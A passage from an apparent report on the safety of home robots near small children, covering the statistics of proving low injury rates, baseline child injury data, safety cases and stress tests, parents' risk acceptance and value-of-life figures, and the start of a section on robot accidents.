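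Some protections can partly take the place of consent. A toddler cannot weigh a risk, but can cry, back away or refuse to enter the room, and the adults should treat any of these as a withdrawal from the trial. Pablo-Martí and Mir Fernández recommend that payments to host families not pressure them into taking part. This matters most for poorer families, who might otherwise accept a risk that richer ones would refuse.

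Other suggested measures include notices for visitors, a way to opt out of recording and an open log of complaints. A notice on the door may be enough to protect an adult guest's privacy, but it does not protect a visiting toddler whose parents have not agreed to the trial. The robot should stop working until that child leaves.

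## How much safe operation counts as proof

Before a robot moves to a riskier stage, someone must decide whether its record is good enough. A short record is hard to interpret because serious injuries to children are rare. Suppose one robot seriously injures a child once in 100,000 hours on average, and another once in 10 million. In a 1,000-hour trial, the more dangerous robot has a 99% chance of causing no serious injury and the safer one has a 99.99% chance, so the trial would almost certainly end the same way for both.

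### The rule of three

If serious injuries happen at random at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the probability of seeing none in $N$ hours is $e^{-\lambda N}$. To find how high the rate could plausibly be after a clean record, set this probability to 5% and solve for $\lambda$:

$$e^{-\lambda N} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

If a robot runs for $N$ hours without injuring anyone, the 95% upper bound on its injury rate is $3/N$ per hour, which statisticians call the rule of three. A robot with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of running that long without an injury. This is different from a 95% chance that the robot is safe, which also depends on what people had reason to believe before the trial.

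Sunday's laundry trial included about 62 hours of folding. If nobody was hurt, the upper bound on the injury rate is one every 21 hours. The robot is almost certainly much safer than that, but 62 hours of folding alone aren't enough to show it.

Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (2024) dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives an exact bound, $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, where $n$ is the number of people or homes. For Sunday's 20 homes, the bound is 14%, so the trial could have missed a problem that affects one home in seven or eight.

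*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock at the research organisation RAND, brought this argument into the debate about driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company's cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

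That assumes a perfect record. If the cars killed people at the same rate as human drivers, the company would need to observe about 96 deaths to measure that rate to within 20%, which would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Injuries are more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so a few million miles could be enough to test an injury target. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot prove safety before cars go on sale.

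A participant in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an engineers' mailing-list discussion, asks why the fleet should have only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, the time needed falls from 400 years to 14. This is correct, but the public would probably have already bought the cars in a fleet that large, so many people would have taken the risk before there was proof.

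### Child-exposed hours

An illustrative target for a home robot is fewer than one serious child injury per 10 million hours. Under the rule of three, robots would need 30 million hours without such an injury to show that they meet it. If 10,000 robots each work four hours a day, they log 14.6 million hours a year and reach the total in about two years.

Most of those hours reveal little about children. If 30% of the homes have small children, and a child is within the robot's reach for a quarter of its working time, the useful total is

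$$14.6 \text{ million} \times 0.30 \times 0.25 \approx 1.1 \text{ million hours a year}$$

These are child-exposed hours, meaning hours of robot operation during which a small child is within its reach. Collecting 30 million of them would take about 27 years. Fleet size changes the answer in proportion:

| Robots in use | Child-exposed hours a year | Time to reach 30 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 110,000 | 274 years |
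| 10,000 | 1.1 million | 27 years |
| 100,000 | 11 million | 2.7 years |
| 1,000,000 | 110 million | about 100 days |

A single serious injury raises the requirement from 30 million hours to about 47 million. Even robots that are safer than the target can fail this test. A robot twice as safe as the target has only a 22% chance of getting through 30 million hours without a serious injury, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance.

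A large fleet also does harm faster if the robot turns out to be worse than expected. At a true rate of one serious injury per million child-exposed hours, 10,000 robots would seriously injure about one child a year, and a million robots about two a week. With the larger fleet, several more children could be hurt before the company understood the first case.

The total can also include too little evidence about some age groups or kinds of home. The rule of three applies separately to each age group, so if crawling babies account for a tenth of the 30 million hours, the upper bound for them is one injury per million hours. Many hours may also come from few homes. The 10,000 robots would be in only 3,000 homes with small children. Even if none of those families ever had an accident, one home in 1,000 could have a layout or family habit that makes the robot dangerous.

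Child-exposed hours also leave out delayed harm, such as a cut from a knife that the robot put down while the children were away. The company should count those injuries too.

### How often small children get hurt anyway

Official injury figures help show whether a target is strict. CDC's *10 Leading Causes of Nonfatal Emergency Department Visits, United States 2023* covers injuries both inside and outside the home. *Product Instability or Tip-Over Injuries and Fatalities* (Suchy, 2024) gives yearly averages for falling furniture, televisions and appliances from 2020 to 2022. The hourly rates below assume 15.6 million American children aged one to four, each awake for 12 hours a day.

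| Cause, ages 1–4 | Emergency visits a year | Visits per 10 million waking hours |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | 645,775 | 95 |
| Being struck by, or running into, something | 215,899 | 32 |
| Burns | 38,168 | 5.6 |
| Dog bites | 30,515 | 4.5 |
| Furniture, television and appliance tip-overs | about 4,800 | 0.7 |

Most of these visits are for minor injuries. Safe Kids' *Unintentional Injuries Among Children Ages 1–4 in 2018* counts 1,412,345 emergency visits and 47,201 hospital stays, or one stay for every 30 visits. Figures for Washington State in 2024, published by Lewis County, give one stay for every 68 visits among children of all ages. A company could therefore make its robot look dozens of times safer by comparing hospital stays for the robot with emergency visits for everything else.

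If a serious injury is one that leads to a hospital stay, small children have about seven serious accidental injuries per 10 million waking hours. A robot that just met the illustrative target would add one per 10 million hours that a child spent within its reach, raising the rate during those hours by about a seventh. If every American child aged one to four spent an hour a day near such a robot, about 570 of them would be seriously injured by one each year. Even if a company could prove that its robot met the target, parents might not tolerate that many injuries.

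Comparing a robot's injuries with those from falls makes the robot look safest, but it is also the least fair comparison. Toddlers fall while learning to walk and climb, and they would keep falling with a robot in the house, so the robot's injuries would add to those from falls.

Tip-overs are a closer match, because a heavy household object lands on a child and manufacturers can help prevent it. They are most frequent among one-year-olds, at 46 emergency visits per 100,000 children a year, compared with 19 among four-year-olds. But Suchy's estimates for everyone under 18 fell from 18,400 injuries in 2013 to 7,100 in 2022, while flat screens were replacing heavy televisions. The US product-safety regulator also credits its campaign to anchor furniture to walls (CPSC, 2025). A robot that only matched the safety of furniture in 2013 would therefore fall well short of the more recent baseline.

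A dog, like a robot, moves by itself and reacts to what the child does. However, the figure in the table averages over all children, including those who seldom meet a dog, so the rate per hour spent near a dog must be higher. That higher rate would be the right comparison for a child-exposed hour.

The official tables give no rate of injuries to small children from powered appliances, which would be a natural baseline. *Consumer Product-Related Injuries and Deaths in the United States* (Schroeder, 2026) lists the 20 product groups with the most injuries across all ages, and kitchen and cleaning appliances are not among them. Suchy found too few cases of appliances falling on children to make a reliable estimate.

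The fairest comparison is with the same family without the robot. A parent carrying a hot pan can also trip over a toddler, and a parent who no longer has to do the dishes may watch the child more closely or may leave the room. A company with a waiting list could test the overall effect by randomly choosing which families get robots first and comparing all child injuries in the two groups.

Such a trial could detect only a large effect. About 9 in 100 small children have an emergency visit each year. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% rise in that rate, the company would need to follow roughly 16,000 children in each group for a year. A 10% rise is about 900 extra visits per 100,000 children each year, nearly 30 times the number from tip-overs.

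### What makes a clean record less convincing

**Software updates.** The rule of three assumes a constant rate. Another post in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* points out that all the collected evidence is relevant only if nothing changes. Home robots will change more often than most machines. If a company with 10,000 robots releases a new policy every month, each version collects about 91,000 child-exposed hours. If no serious injury occurs in those hours, the upper bound for that version, using only those hours, is one serious injury per 30,000 hours, which is more than 300 times the target.

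After an update, a reasonable compromise is to keep the safety evidence for unchanged parts and repeat the tests for everything the update could affect. Discarding the whole record would be too strict because the padding, motors and brakes stay the same, but keeping all of it would be too lenient because retraining can make a policy worse. This compromise works best if most of the protection comes from a safety filter that updates don't change. Updating robots in family homes less often would also let each version build up a longer record.

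**Under-reporting.** If the company hears of only a fraction $q$ of injuries, the upper bound after no reported injuries rises from $3/N$ to $3/(qN)$. If it hears of only half, it needs twice as many hours to reach the same bound. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long.

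Injury counts can miss many cases. Schroeder estimates that US emergency departments treated 15.1 million of the 38.8 million product-related injuries that received medical care in 2024, and no system counts all 38.8 million. Serious injuries are more likely to reach a hospital, but the record may not mention the robot. Suchy warns that hospital notes are so brief that they may omit furniture that fell with a television. A scalded toddler may be too young to explain that a robot left the mug within reach. A legal duty to report accidents helps only after someone has connected the injury with the robot.

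The robot's logs can fill part of this gap. They can record every hard contact, including ones the parents did not see, but not what happened to a mug after the robot left the room.

The first customers may be more careful than later ones, watching the robot closely and calling the child away when it starts to move. Tau picks its households from applicants, and Sunday drew its trial homes from a waiting list. If these people prevent four out of five accidents, the same robot would cause five times as many in homes where nobody is watching. Even careful buyers will probably relax after a few quiet months. The company can check for this by recording how often an adult is in the room and analysing the unsupervised hours separately.

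### Near misses and interventions

A near miss is an event that could have hurt someone but did not, such as a robot's hand swinging just past a child's face. Near misses are more common than injuries, so a company can measure their rate much sooner. It needs 96 events to estimate a rate to within 20%, according to Kalra and Paddock's formula. If near misses happen once per 1,000 child-exposed hours, 10,000 robots would record 96 of them in about a month.

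It is hard to estimate the injury rate from near misses. If one near miss in 10,000 ends in a serious injury, the robot in this example just meets the target, but if one in 1,000 does, its injury rate is ten times the target. Nobody has measured this ratio for home robots, and it could change with each update, since a new policy might have fewer near misses but at higher speeds.

Near-miss counts are therefore much more useful for comparing two versions of a robot than for proving that either is safe. A sudden rise after an update is a good reason to withdraw it immediately. A fall is only mildly reassuring until someone has checked which kinds of near miss became rarer.

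Interventions provide similar evidence. Tsai and colleagues want researchers to report an outside intervention as a rescue rather than credit the robot with preventing the harm. Engineers can replay the recording of each intervention in a simulator to estimate what the robot would have done if nobody had stepped in. Developers of driverless cars already do something similar after a test driver takes over. The estimate depends on how well the simulator predicts the child's next movement.

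Software can flag some of these moments. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents Sentinel, a monitor that checks for erratic changes in the policy's planned movements and uses a vision-language model to assess whether the task is progressing. Sentinel has no formal guarantee of detecting failures, and it detects them only as they occur.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a program that raises an alarm when the camera images look unfamiliar and the robot's policy is also uncertain about its next movement. It predicted 91% of failures in tests. A version that responds to either sign alone is more sensitive and may suit robots that could endanger people, but it raises more false alarms.

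These programs detect failed tasks, but a near miss can happen during a successful one. If the robot smoothly passes a saucepan over a toddler's head in a familiar kitchen, neither program is likely to flag it. The company would also need to track the distance between the child and anything the robot is moving or carrying.

### Deliberate stress tests

Engineers can save years by creating dangerous situations on purpose. The overall injury rate is a sum over situations:

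$$\lambda = \sum_i f_i\, p_i$$

where $f_i$ is how often situation $i$ arises per child-exposed hour and $p_i$ is the chance that it ends in a serious injury. Suppose a child runs into the robot's path once every 100 hours. To keep this situation's contribution below one injury per 10 million hours, $p_i$ must be below 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, this takes 300,000 trials with a child dummy and no dangerous impact. At two minutes per trial, ten test rigs running day and night would finish in six weeks.

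Current tests are much smaller. *SafeManip* (2026), a simulated benchmark that checks whether robots follow safety rules throughout a task, covers 90 tasks and runs each policy 50 times per task. If a policy breaks no rules in 50 runs of a task, its true violation rate on that task could still be as high as 6%. A policy with no violations in all 4,500 runs could still break a rule once in every 1,500 runs.

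Well-chosen trials are more informative. Tsai and colleagues propose starting from realistic chores and past accidents, changing one detail at a time, and continuing from the versions that come closest to harm. They would then test the worst cases in a physical arena. *ROBOGATE* (2026) similarly concentrates its simulated trials near the boundary where a policy begins to fail. It varies eight conditions, including the object's weight, friction and the number of obstacles, and treats any collision as unacceptable.

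Failure rates from such tests don't apply directly to homes, because engineers chose hard cases. To estimate a rate for homes, they must weight each result by how often the situation arises there, and for small children those frequencies are mostly guesses. Tsai and colleagues also warn against presenting a measured force or a spill as direct evidence of human injury.

The larger problem is situations that the sum leaves out. None of *ROBOGATE*'s eight conditions involves a person, so a robot could pass every trial without encountering a child. Stress tests can provide strong evidence about dangers that engineers have thought of and can reproduce realistically, but almost none about other dangers. Ordinary operation in real homes is still the best way to discover those.

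### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument that connects a specific safety claim to its evidence. Tsai and colleagues want such a claim to specify the harm it rules out, its evidence and assumptions, who can change or bypass the protection, and how the robot can still recover if something goes wrong.

For example, a company might claim that its wheeled robot can fold laundry at a table with a toddler in the room and cause fewer than one serious injury per 10 million hours. It could support the claim with tests on a dummy of the arm's hardest possible blow, a calculation that the base cannot tip over, and a locked program that stops the robot from picking up scissors. The case would also state its assumptions, such as the child being unable to climb onto the table. If a customer reports a child on the table, everyone can see which part of the argument has failed.

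Some parts of a safety case can rest on established engineering calculations. Ding and colleagues describe how engineers calculate the dangerous failure rate of an emergency stop from the tested lifetime of its switches, the share of faults it detects by itself, and the chance that one cause disables both of its channels. This calculation can support a very low rate without millions of hours of observation. But the result applies only to the devices analyzed, and there is no comparable method yet for a learned policy.

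A safety case can also be persuasive but wrong, because the company usually writes it and a hazard nobody thought of leaves no visible gap in the argument. Independent reviewers with access to the robot and its logs should therefore try to disprove it. A case that only the company's staff have checked deserves much less trust.

The case also gives the company a starting point to which operating hours can add. The post on the need for nothing to change also argues for this approach, since nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions first. Suppose the case justifies 90% confidence that the robot causes one serious injury per 10 million child-exposed hours, and leaves a 10% chance that the true rate is one per million. After a clean first year with 10,000 robots, or 1.1 million child-exposed hours, the confidence becomes

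$$\frac{0.9\,e^{-0.11}}{0.9\,e^{-0.11} + 0.1\,e^{-1.1}} \approx 0.96$$

If the worse possibility is one injury per 5 million hours instead, the same year without injuries raises the confidence only from 90% to 91%. A year of safe operation is therefore useful evidence that a robot is not ten times worse than its maker believes, but only weak evidence that it is not twice as bad.

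## How much risk parents accept

People consider more than the odds when they decide which risks to accept, and they decide differently for a child than for themselves. Even if a company proved that its robot seriously injures a child less than once in 10 million child-exposed hours, many parents could refuse to have it at home, including some who accept the risk of a home swimming pool.

### Choice, control and dread

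In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to work out acceptable risk from accident statistics. He assumed that if a society had lived with an activity for years, its death rate showed how much danger people would put up with for the benefit. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, summarise his results. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. The acceptable risk $R$ also seemed to rise with roughly the third power of the benefit $B$:

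$$R \propto B^3$$

If this were right, people would put up with eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

A home robot is hard to place in Starr's scheme because its risk is voluntary for the parent but not for the child. Applied literally, his factor would require a robot that is acceptable to an adult living alone to be 1,000 times safer before it works near a toddler.

Starr's factor should not be taken literally. When Otway and Cohen refitted his data, risk rose with benefit to the power of 1.8 for voluntary activities and about 6 for involuntary ones. The involuntary curve rested on only three points once they left out natural hazards, which have no benefit. Curves with such different slopes cross, so the gap between them depends on the level of benefit at which it is measured, and Otway and Cohen call any fixed ratio speculative. The benefit estimates were also uncertain. Starr valued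 electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, while another simple method gave about $100. Otway and Cohen do accept that choice and personal control are important, so Starr's finding that people accept more risk in voluntary activities is more believable than his estimate of how much more.

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues instead asked people directly. Volunteers rated 30 activities and technologies on nine scales, such as how new the risk was and whether people took it on voluntarily. Two factors explained most of the pattern in the ratings, and Slovic's 1987 article *Perception of Risk* made them widely known. "Dread" covers dangers that feel uncontrollable, deadly or catastrophic, or that fall on people other than those who benefit. "Unknown" covers dangers that are new, delayed, hard to observe or poorly understood.

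In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the 1978 study with 83 Americans recruited online. The ranking of the 30 risks had hardly changed in 35 years. Dread had become more influential, and lack of choice and control now contributed more to it. On a scale where each person gave the least risky item a 10, home appliances averaged 19, motor vehicles 50 and handguns 77. A robot maker would clearly like people to see its product as an appliance, but they may not see a machine that walks and has hands that way.

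Fox-Glassman and Weber also give a simple model of how people decide:

$$\text{willingness to take a risk} = \text{perceived benefit} - b \times \text{perceived risk}$$

Here $b$ is the weight a person gives to risk. If a father rejects a robot that his childless neighbour buys, he may perceive more danger, give the same danger more weight, or both. Better safety evidence can change only how much danger he perceives.

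In a kitchen, the risk parents accept probably depends a great deal on how much control they feel they have. A parent carrying a hot pan can look down and stop for a child, but has to trust a robot to do the same. An emergency button would restore some feeling of control but improve safety less, since a running toddler can reach the robot before an adult reaches the button. A company could therefore make its robot more acceptable to parents without making it much safer.

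Familiarity can mislead parents in the same way. A humanoid is new, and even its makers cannot list everything its policy might do, so it should rate high on the "unknown" factor. After six months without an incident, it will feel ordinary and the family will think it much less risky, although six months in one home is almost no evidence about rare injuries.

People dread a harm more when they can picture it vividly. Parents can easily imagine a 30 kg robot falling on a baby, but a hot drink left near the edge of a table is less alarming, so they may ask many questions about the robot falling and few about hot drinks. Home robots would normally injure people one at a time, which makes them less frightening than a danger that can kill hundreds at once, although a bad software update could make thousands of robots dangerous on the same night.

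The benefits of a home robot, such as folded laundry, are easy to see, but they go mostly to the adults, while the child bears much of the risk. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, which Slovic reviewed, lists threats to children, imposed risks and human-made risks among the factors that increase fear. Vaccines have all three features, as the list points out, and most parents still accept them. But a vaccine protects the child who takes the risk, a much larger benefit than the child gets from a robot that does the dishes.

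### What parents will pay to make a child safer

Economists measure how much people value safety by what they will pay for it. Robinson, Raich and Hammitt (2019), in *Valuing Children's Fatality Risk Reductions*, give the example of someone who would pay $900 to cut their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Dividing the payment by the change in risk gives the value per statistical life:

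$$\text{VSL} = \frac{\$900}{1/10{,}000} = \$9 \text{ million}$$

The $9 million figure is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in risk, not a sum for which anyone would agree to die.

For adults, economists often use the extra pay in dangerous jobs to estimate the rate at which people trade money for risk. Toddlers have no income and cannot understand questions about this trade-off, so researchers usually ask their parents. Robinson and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that parents know their children well and already make safety decisions for them. To compare children and adults fairly, they included only studies that used the same method to value risks to both.

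In seven studies reviewed by Robinson and colleagues, the value placed on a child's safety was 1.2 to 3.0 times the value placed on an adult's, with a midpoint of 2.1. The published version of their paper gives a wider range of 0.6 to 2.9, with most estimates above 1.5. Nobody fully understands why parents value a child's safety more. Parents may be thinking of the years a child has left, or feel that everyone deserves a chance at a full life.

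These ratios briefly became US policy. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Notice of Availability of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life* (2024) valued a statistical life at $13 million for an adult and $26 million for a child. The commission argued that using a single value for all ages understates the benefit of rules that protect children.

The commission withdrew the doubling less than two years later and went back to one value for all ages. In its withdrawal notice in the Federal Register (2026), it objected that the doubling was based on a few surveys, some of them of parents in Milan and Orlando. The surveys concerned deaths from illnesses such as cancer and food poisoning, and none involved a consumer product. The commission also objected that the value assigned to a person would halve on their 18th birthday, while a baby and a 17-year-old would be valued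 the same.

In 2012, the OECD recommended setting the value of a statistical life (VSL) for children at 1.5 to 2 times the adult value, according to its *Potential VSL adjustment factors*. A later review found ratios as high as 4.66, but the OECD now considers the evidence too limited and uses one value for everyone.

The criticism of the number is fair, but it gives little reason to doubt that most parents will pay more to protect a child than to protect themselves, since most of the studies suggest they will. Having small children also seems to make adults more careful about their own health. *The effect of children on adult demands for health-risk reductions* reports that younger parents will pay more than other adults of their age to reduce their own health risks, and that the amount rises with each additional young child. A robot maker should therefore not assume that a family will tolerate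 the same risk as the average adult.

### What a one-in-a-million risk costs

Suppose a child's life has a value of $20 million, an illustrative figure between the commission's two. The yearly cost of an added risk of death is then $20 million multiplied by that risk:

| Added risk of death per child, per year | Yearly cost per child | Deaths a year among a million such children |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $20 | 1 |
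| 1 in 100,000 | $200 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $2,000 | 100 |

The illustrative target of one serious injury per 10 million child-exposed hours falls near the top row of the table. A child who spends an hour a day within the robot's reach would have a 1 in 27,000 chance of a serious injury each year. If one in 40 of those injuries were fatal, which is roughly the ratio of deaths to hospital stays for accidents among young American children, the annual risk of death would be about 1 in 1.1 million, equivalent to a cost of $18 a year.

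The benefit can be put in dollars too. *Humanoid Home Robots* (2025), a survey of more than 1,000 American consumers by the consultancy Altman Solon, found that 54% expected a home robot to save them six hours a week or less, and 61% would pay at most $14 for each hour saved. Six hours a week at $14 an hour comes to about $4,400 a year. For a family that got the robot free, that would exceed the dollar value of a 1 in 10,000 risk to its child by about $2,400.

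Hardly any parent would agree to that. About 1 in 13,000 American children aged one to four die in an accident each year, so the robot would more than double that risk. Parents who refuse are not necessarily irrational, because this calculation leaves out several things they have reason to care about.

The most important problem with the $20 million figure is that it comes from studies of what people would pay to remove a risk, while a parent who buys a robot accepts a new risk in return for a benefit. Robinson and colleagues excluded studies of how much compensation people would want for accepting a risk, partly because the two kinds of answer differ by large and unpredictable amounts. A mother who would pay $2,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 danger might not accept the same danger for $20,000.

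The sum also combines gains and losses as if they belonged to one person. The parents gain the free evenings, but the child, who has not agreed to the risk, might be killed. Many people would think that wrong whatever the total.

Families may also be able to get the same benefit with less risk. If running the robot only after bedtime removed nine-tenths of a 1 in 100,000 risk, that precaution would be worth $180 a year by the same calculation. A family that would find this only a small inconvenience should do it, even though the original risk looked acceptable against $4,400. The calculation is more useful for choosing between precautions than for deciding whether a robot is safe enough.

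This calculation also covers only deaths. The commission calculates the cost of non-fatal injuries separately, and the cost of scalds and broken bones could easily exceed the $18. Finally, the calculation requires a known risk, but the maker of a new robot may not know whether the risk is 1 in a million or 1 in 100,000. A cautious parent can reasonably treat that uncertainty as a reason to wait.

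### What people say about robots at home

Older surveys suggest that people view robots near children less favorably than robots in general. In a 2012 Eurobarometer poll of about 27,000 people across the European Union, 70% had a positive view of robots, but 60% wanted to ban them from caring for children, elderly people and disabled people. That poll is now 14 years old, and the question was about providing care, which is a much more intimate job than folding laundry in the same room as a child. In Robohub's *Poll shows bots seen more as appliance than companion* (2014), 77% of readers thought they would benefit from a personal robot and 51% thought their children would. Those readers were robot enthusiasts, so the difference between the two answers is more informative than either percentage.

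The Altman Solon survey is much more recent and describes its sample as representative. About half of respondents worried about the safety of having a human-sized robot at home, and the main worries were physical danger and intimidation. Surprisingly, respondents with children were about as comfortable with the idea as those without. This is the most relevant published result on parents.

The similar comfort levels of parents and other respondents may mean less than they seem to. The consultancy does not publish the number of parents or the exact question. If 300 of 1,000 respondents had children, the survey could easily miss a difference of up to seven percentage points. Some of those children may be teenagers. Parents also have more housework, so in the model above, a larger perceived benefit could cancel out a larger perceived risk and leave them equally comfortable. Someone can also be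 comfortable owning a robot but intend to keep it switched off whenever the baby is on the floor.

The survey found that people liked soft-looking humanoids better than taller, more imposing ones such as Tesla's Optimus. Softness can therefore make a robot more appealing as well as safer.

In *Attitudes towards Humanoid Robots for In-Home Assistance*, Radka, Layne and Cakmak ran two studies on whether people prefer one humanoid or several special-purpose robots. They showed 76 people in the United States and Britain AI-generated pictures of robots helping older adults with eight tasks. In the first study, with 40 people, 45% preferred the special-purpose robots and 37.5% preferred the humanoid. In the second, with 36, the figures were about 58% and 36%. Participants in the second study felt significantly safer with the special-purpose robot for five tasks, including vacuuming and laundry,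 and did not feel safer with the humanoid for any.

Between 17% and 56% of the second group rejected the humanoid, depending on the task. People objected most strongly to it carrying a person on the stairs, worrying that it would trip, glitch or run out of battery. Asking parents only whether they would accept "a home robot" misses these differences, because the same family might welcome one that folds towels but forbid it to lift a child out of a cot.

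Even these results are probably too favourable. Radka and colleagues told participants to assume that the robots had been extensively tested and approved by the FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, and several participants gave this as their reason for feeling safe. When the researchers asked a panel of six disabled people at a conference whether they would want a humanoid to help them every day, all six said no. Six people at one event cannot represent disabled people generally, but they had to imagine a robot in their own daily lives, which is harder to do when looking at a picture of one in someone else's life.

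Other studies examine why people would use a robot. Fischer, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Astro, I'm Home!*, showed people a video of under three minutes in which Amazon's Astro, a small wheeled robot without arms, moved around a home and monitored it. They analysed 198 usable responses with a method that reduces the weights of weak predictors to zero. The strongest predictors of whether someone intended to use the robot were ease of use (weight 0.15), trust (0.14) and expected usefulness (0.13). Enjoyment and the opinions of people close to the respondents also predicted intention. The model explained 55% of the variation in intention among responses not used to fit it.

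If the result carries over to stronger robots, a parent who finds NEO useful and easy to operate may want it without having thought much about injuries. That is far from certain, because Astro cannot swing an arm or drop a saucepan, the respondents were already fairly familiar with robots, and the published results include no measure of physical danger and no comparison of parents with other people.

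Interviews can reveal worries that a rating scale can miss. For *Is it always watching?* (2025), Bell, Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 19 American adults who already used smart-home devices and chatbots. One scenario was buying a social robot for a child. Participants wanted complete control over the child's data and preferred a robot that would ask permission each time it used the data. Bell and colleagues also describe an earlier survey, in which 80% of respondents were parents, that found concern for children and guests, who may not understand what a robot records. Some families may reject a robot because of its cameras before they consider whether its arms are safe.

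None of these studies reports how many parents would let a robot carry laundry through a room where their two-year-old is playing. A useful survey would ask a representative sample of parents that question and vary the child's age, the task, whether an adult is in the room, and the stated risk of injury. The answers would show how much safer parents want a robot to be around a crawling baby than around a five-year-old, which a single question about comfort cannot show.

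### How much safer than a person?

Research on driverless cars comes closer to measuring how much safety people demand. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. One group judged cars with human drivers and the other judged driverless cars. The researchers compared the risk levels that the same share of people accepted in each group. Driverless cars had to be four to five times as safe as human drivers to be tolerable. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about 100 times lower than today's.

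In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) examined why people demand so much safety from self-driving cars. Most drivers believe they are better than average, so a self-driving car that is safer than the average driver may still seem less safe than they are. People also tend to distrust algorithms, even ones that perform well. Both reasons could apply to robots at home. A mother who thinks she is unusually careful with hot pans will compare the robot with herself, and she may judge one spill by a robot more harshly than several of her own.

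Applying the car ratio to housework makes the evidence problem much worse. Nobody has measured how often adults doing chores seriously injure a small child, but suppose it happens once in every 10 million hours that the child is within reach. A robot four times as safe would cause one such injury in 40 million hours. To show this under the rule of three, its maker would need 120 million hours within reach of a child without a serious injury. A fleet of 10,000 robots would take more than a century to log those hours, and a million robots would take about 13 months. Showing that a robot is 100 times as safe would take 3 billion hours.

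The comparison with cars has limits. A driverless car replaces a driver on a trip that would happen anyway, whereas a home robot may add risk by doing chores the family would have skipped, or by working in a room where the child would otherwise have been playing alone. Respondents also answered mainly for themselves as road users, rather than for a child.

People are more cautious about driverless vehicles when the passenger is a child. In *Why people are not willing to let their children ride in driverless school buses* (Anania, Rice and colleagues, 2018), participants were less willing to put a child on a driverless bus than on an ordinary one. In 2025 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, began letting 14- to 17-year-olds in Phoenix ride alone with a parent's permission. This suggests that tolerance can change, but it is weaker evidence of what parents would accept for a toddler beside a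 robot, who can't call for help or leave as a teenager in a taxi can.

### What parents say and what they do

People can sound more worried in surveys than their behaviour suggests. The Independent's *Half of UK children own AI toys despite parental safety fears* (2026) reports a poll of 1,000 British parents for the British Standards Institution. Three-quarters worried that internet-connected AI toys could expose children to unwanted content or put their data at risk, and 47% thought their child would be better off without any AI. Yet half of the children aged 16 and under had at least one AI toy or learning device.

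If half of the parents had bought one of the devices, at least a quarter must have both worried and bought one. This is less contradictory than the headline implies, because the devices included smart tablets, which a school may expect a child to have. The worries were also about data and toys saying unsuitable things, and parents may be less willing to overlook a fear of physical injury.

A recognised safety mark might reassure parents. In the same poll, 91% said such a mark was important for AI toys, and 29% called it essential. Radka's participants also trusted official approval. Together, these findings suggest that many families would rely on someone else's judgement of a robot instead of studying its injury rate. An undeserved mark would then be dangerous, because parents might watch their child less closely.

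Surveys can also overstate people's interest. In the Altman Solon survey, 65% were interested in owning an advanced home robot, but only about 5% would pay $10,000 or more, and a quarter would not buy one at any price. Early buyers will therefore be a small and unusual group. If they let a robot work around their toddlers, that will be weak evidence of how the other 95% would behave.

Dogs show how much danger families accept once they are used to it. Nearly half of American households have one, even though dog bites send small children to the emergency room. Dogs offer affection to children and parents, and people have lived with them for thousands of years. They are also living creatures that most owners believe they understand. A robot that injured small children as often would have none of these advantages.

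Home swimming pools are a more striking case. In *Freakonomics* (2005), Levitt and Dubner estimated that one child under ten drowns each year for every 11,000 US residential pools. At $20 million per life, that costs about $1,800 per pool per year, almost as much as the bottom row of the table. Many pools belong to households without small children, so the risk to a toddler whose home has one is probably higher.

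The fact that parents accept a pool does not mean they ought to accept a robot with a hundredth of the risk. As Otway and Cohen argued against Starr, accident records show how dangerous something was, but not how dangerous people thought it was when they chose it. Many pool owners have probably never seen the drowning figures, and some would put up a fence or fill in the pool if they had. Their behaviour shows that families live with the risk, but not that they would approve of it if they knew the odds, still less that they would approve of a new risk on top.

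Once robots are in family homes, their logs can be a better measure of acceptance than another opinion poll. A company could check whether parents pause the robot when a child wakes from a nap, whether they bar it from the playroom, and how these habits change over the first year. A family that runs its robot only after bedtime has accepted it only in rooms without children, even if both parents tell a survey they are comfortable with it.

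## What an accident does to acceptance

One badly injured child could change how thousands of families use their robots, including families whose robot has never had an accident. No one has seen this happen, because too few home robots are in use. But robots have hurt children in public places, and serious accidents with driverless cars and a home treadmill show how regulators and customers react.

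### Robots that have hurt children

On June 1, 2026, a humanoid robot performing martial arts at an amusement park in Urumqi, China, hit a boy in the stomach with a spinning kick. Children were standing close by, with no clear barrier. The boy doubled over in pain, but his mother later said he had no serious injury. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* identifies the robot as probably a G1 from the Chinese company Unitree, the model on which Ding and colleagues tested emergency stops.

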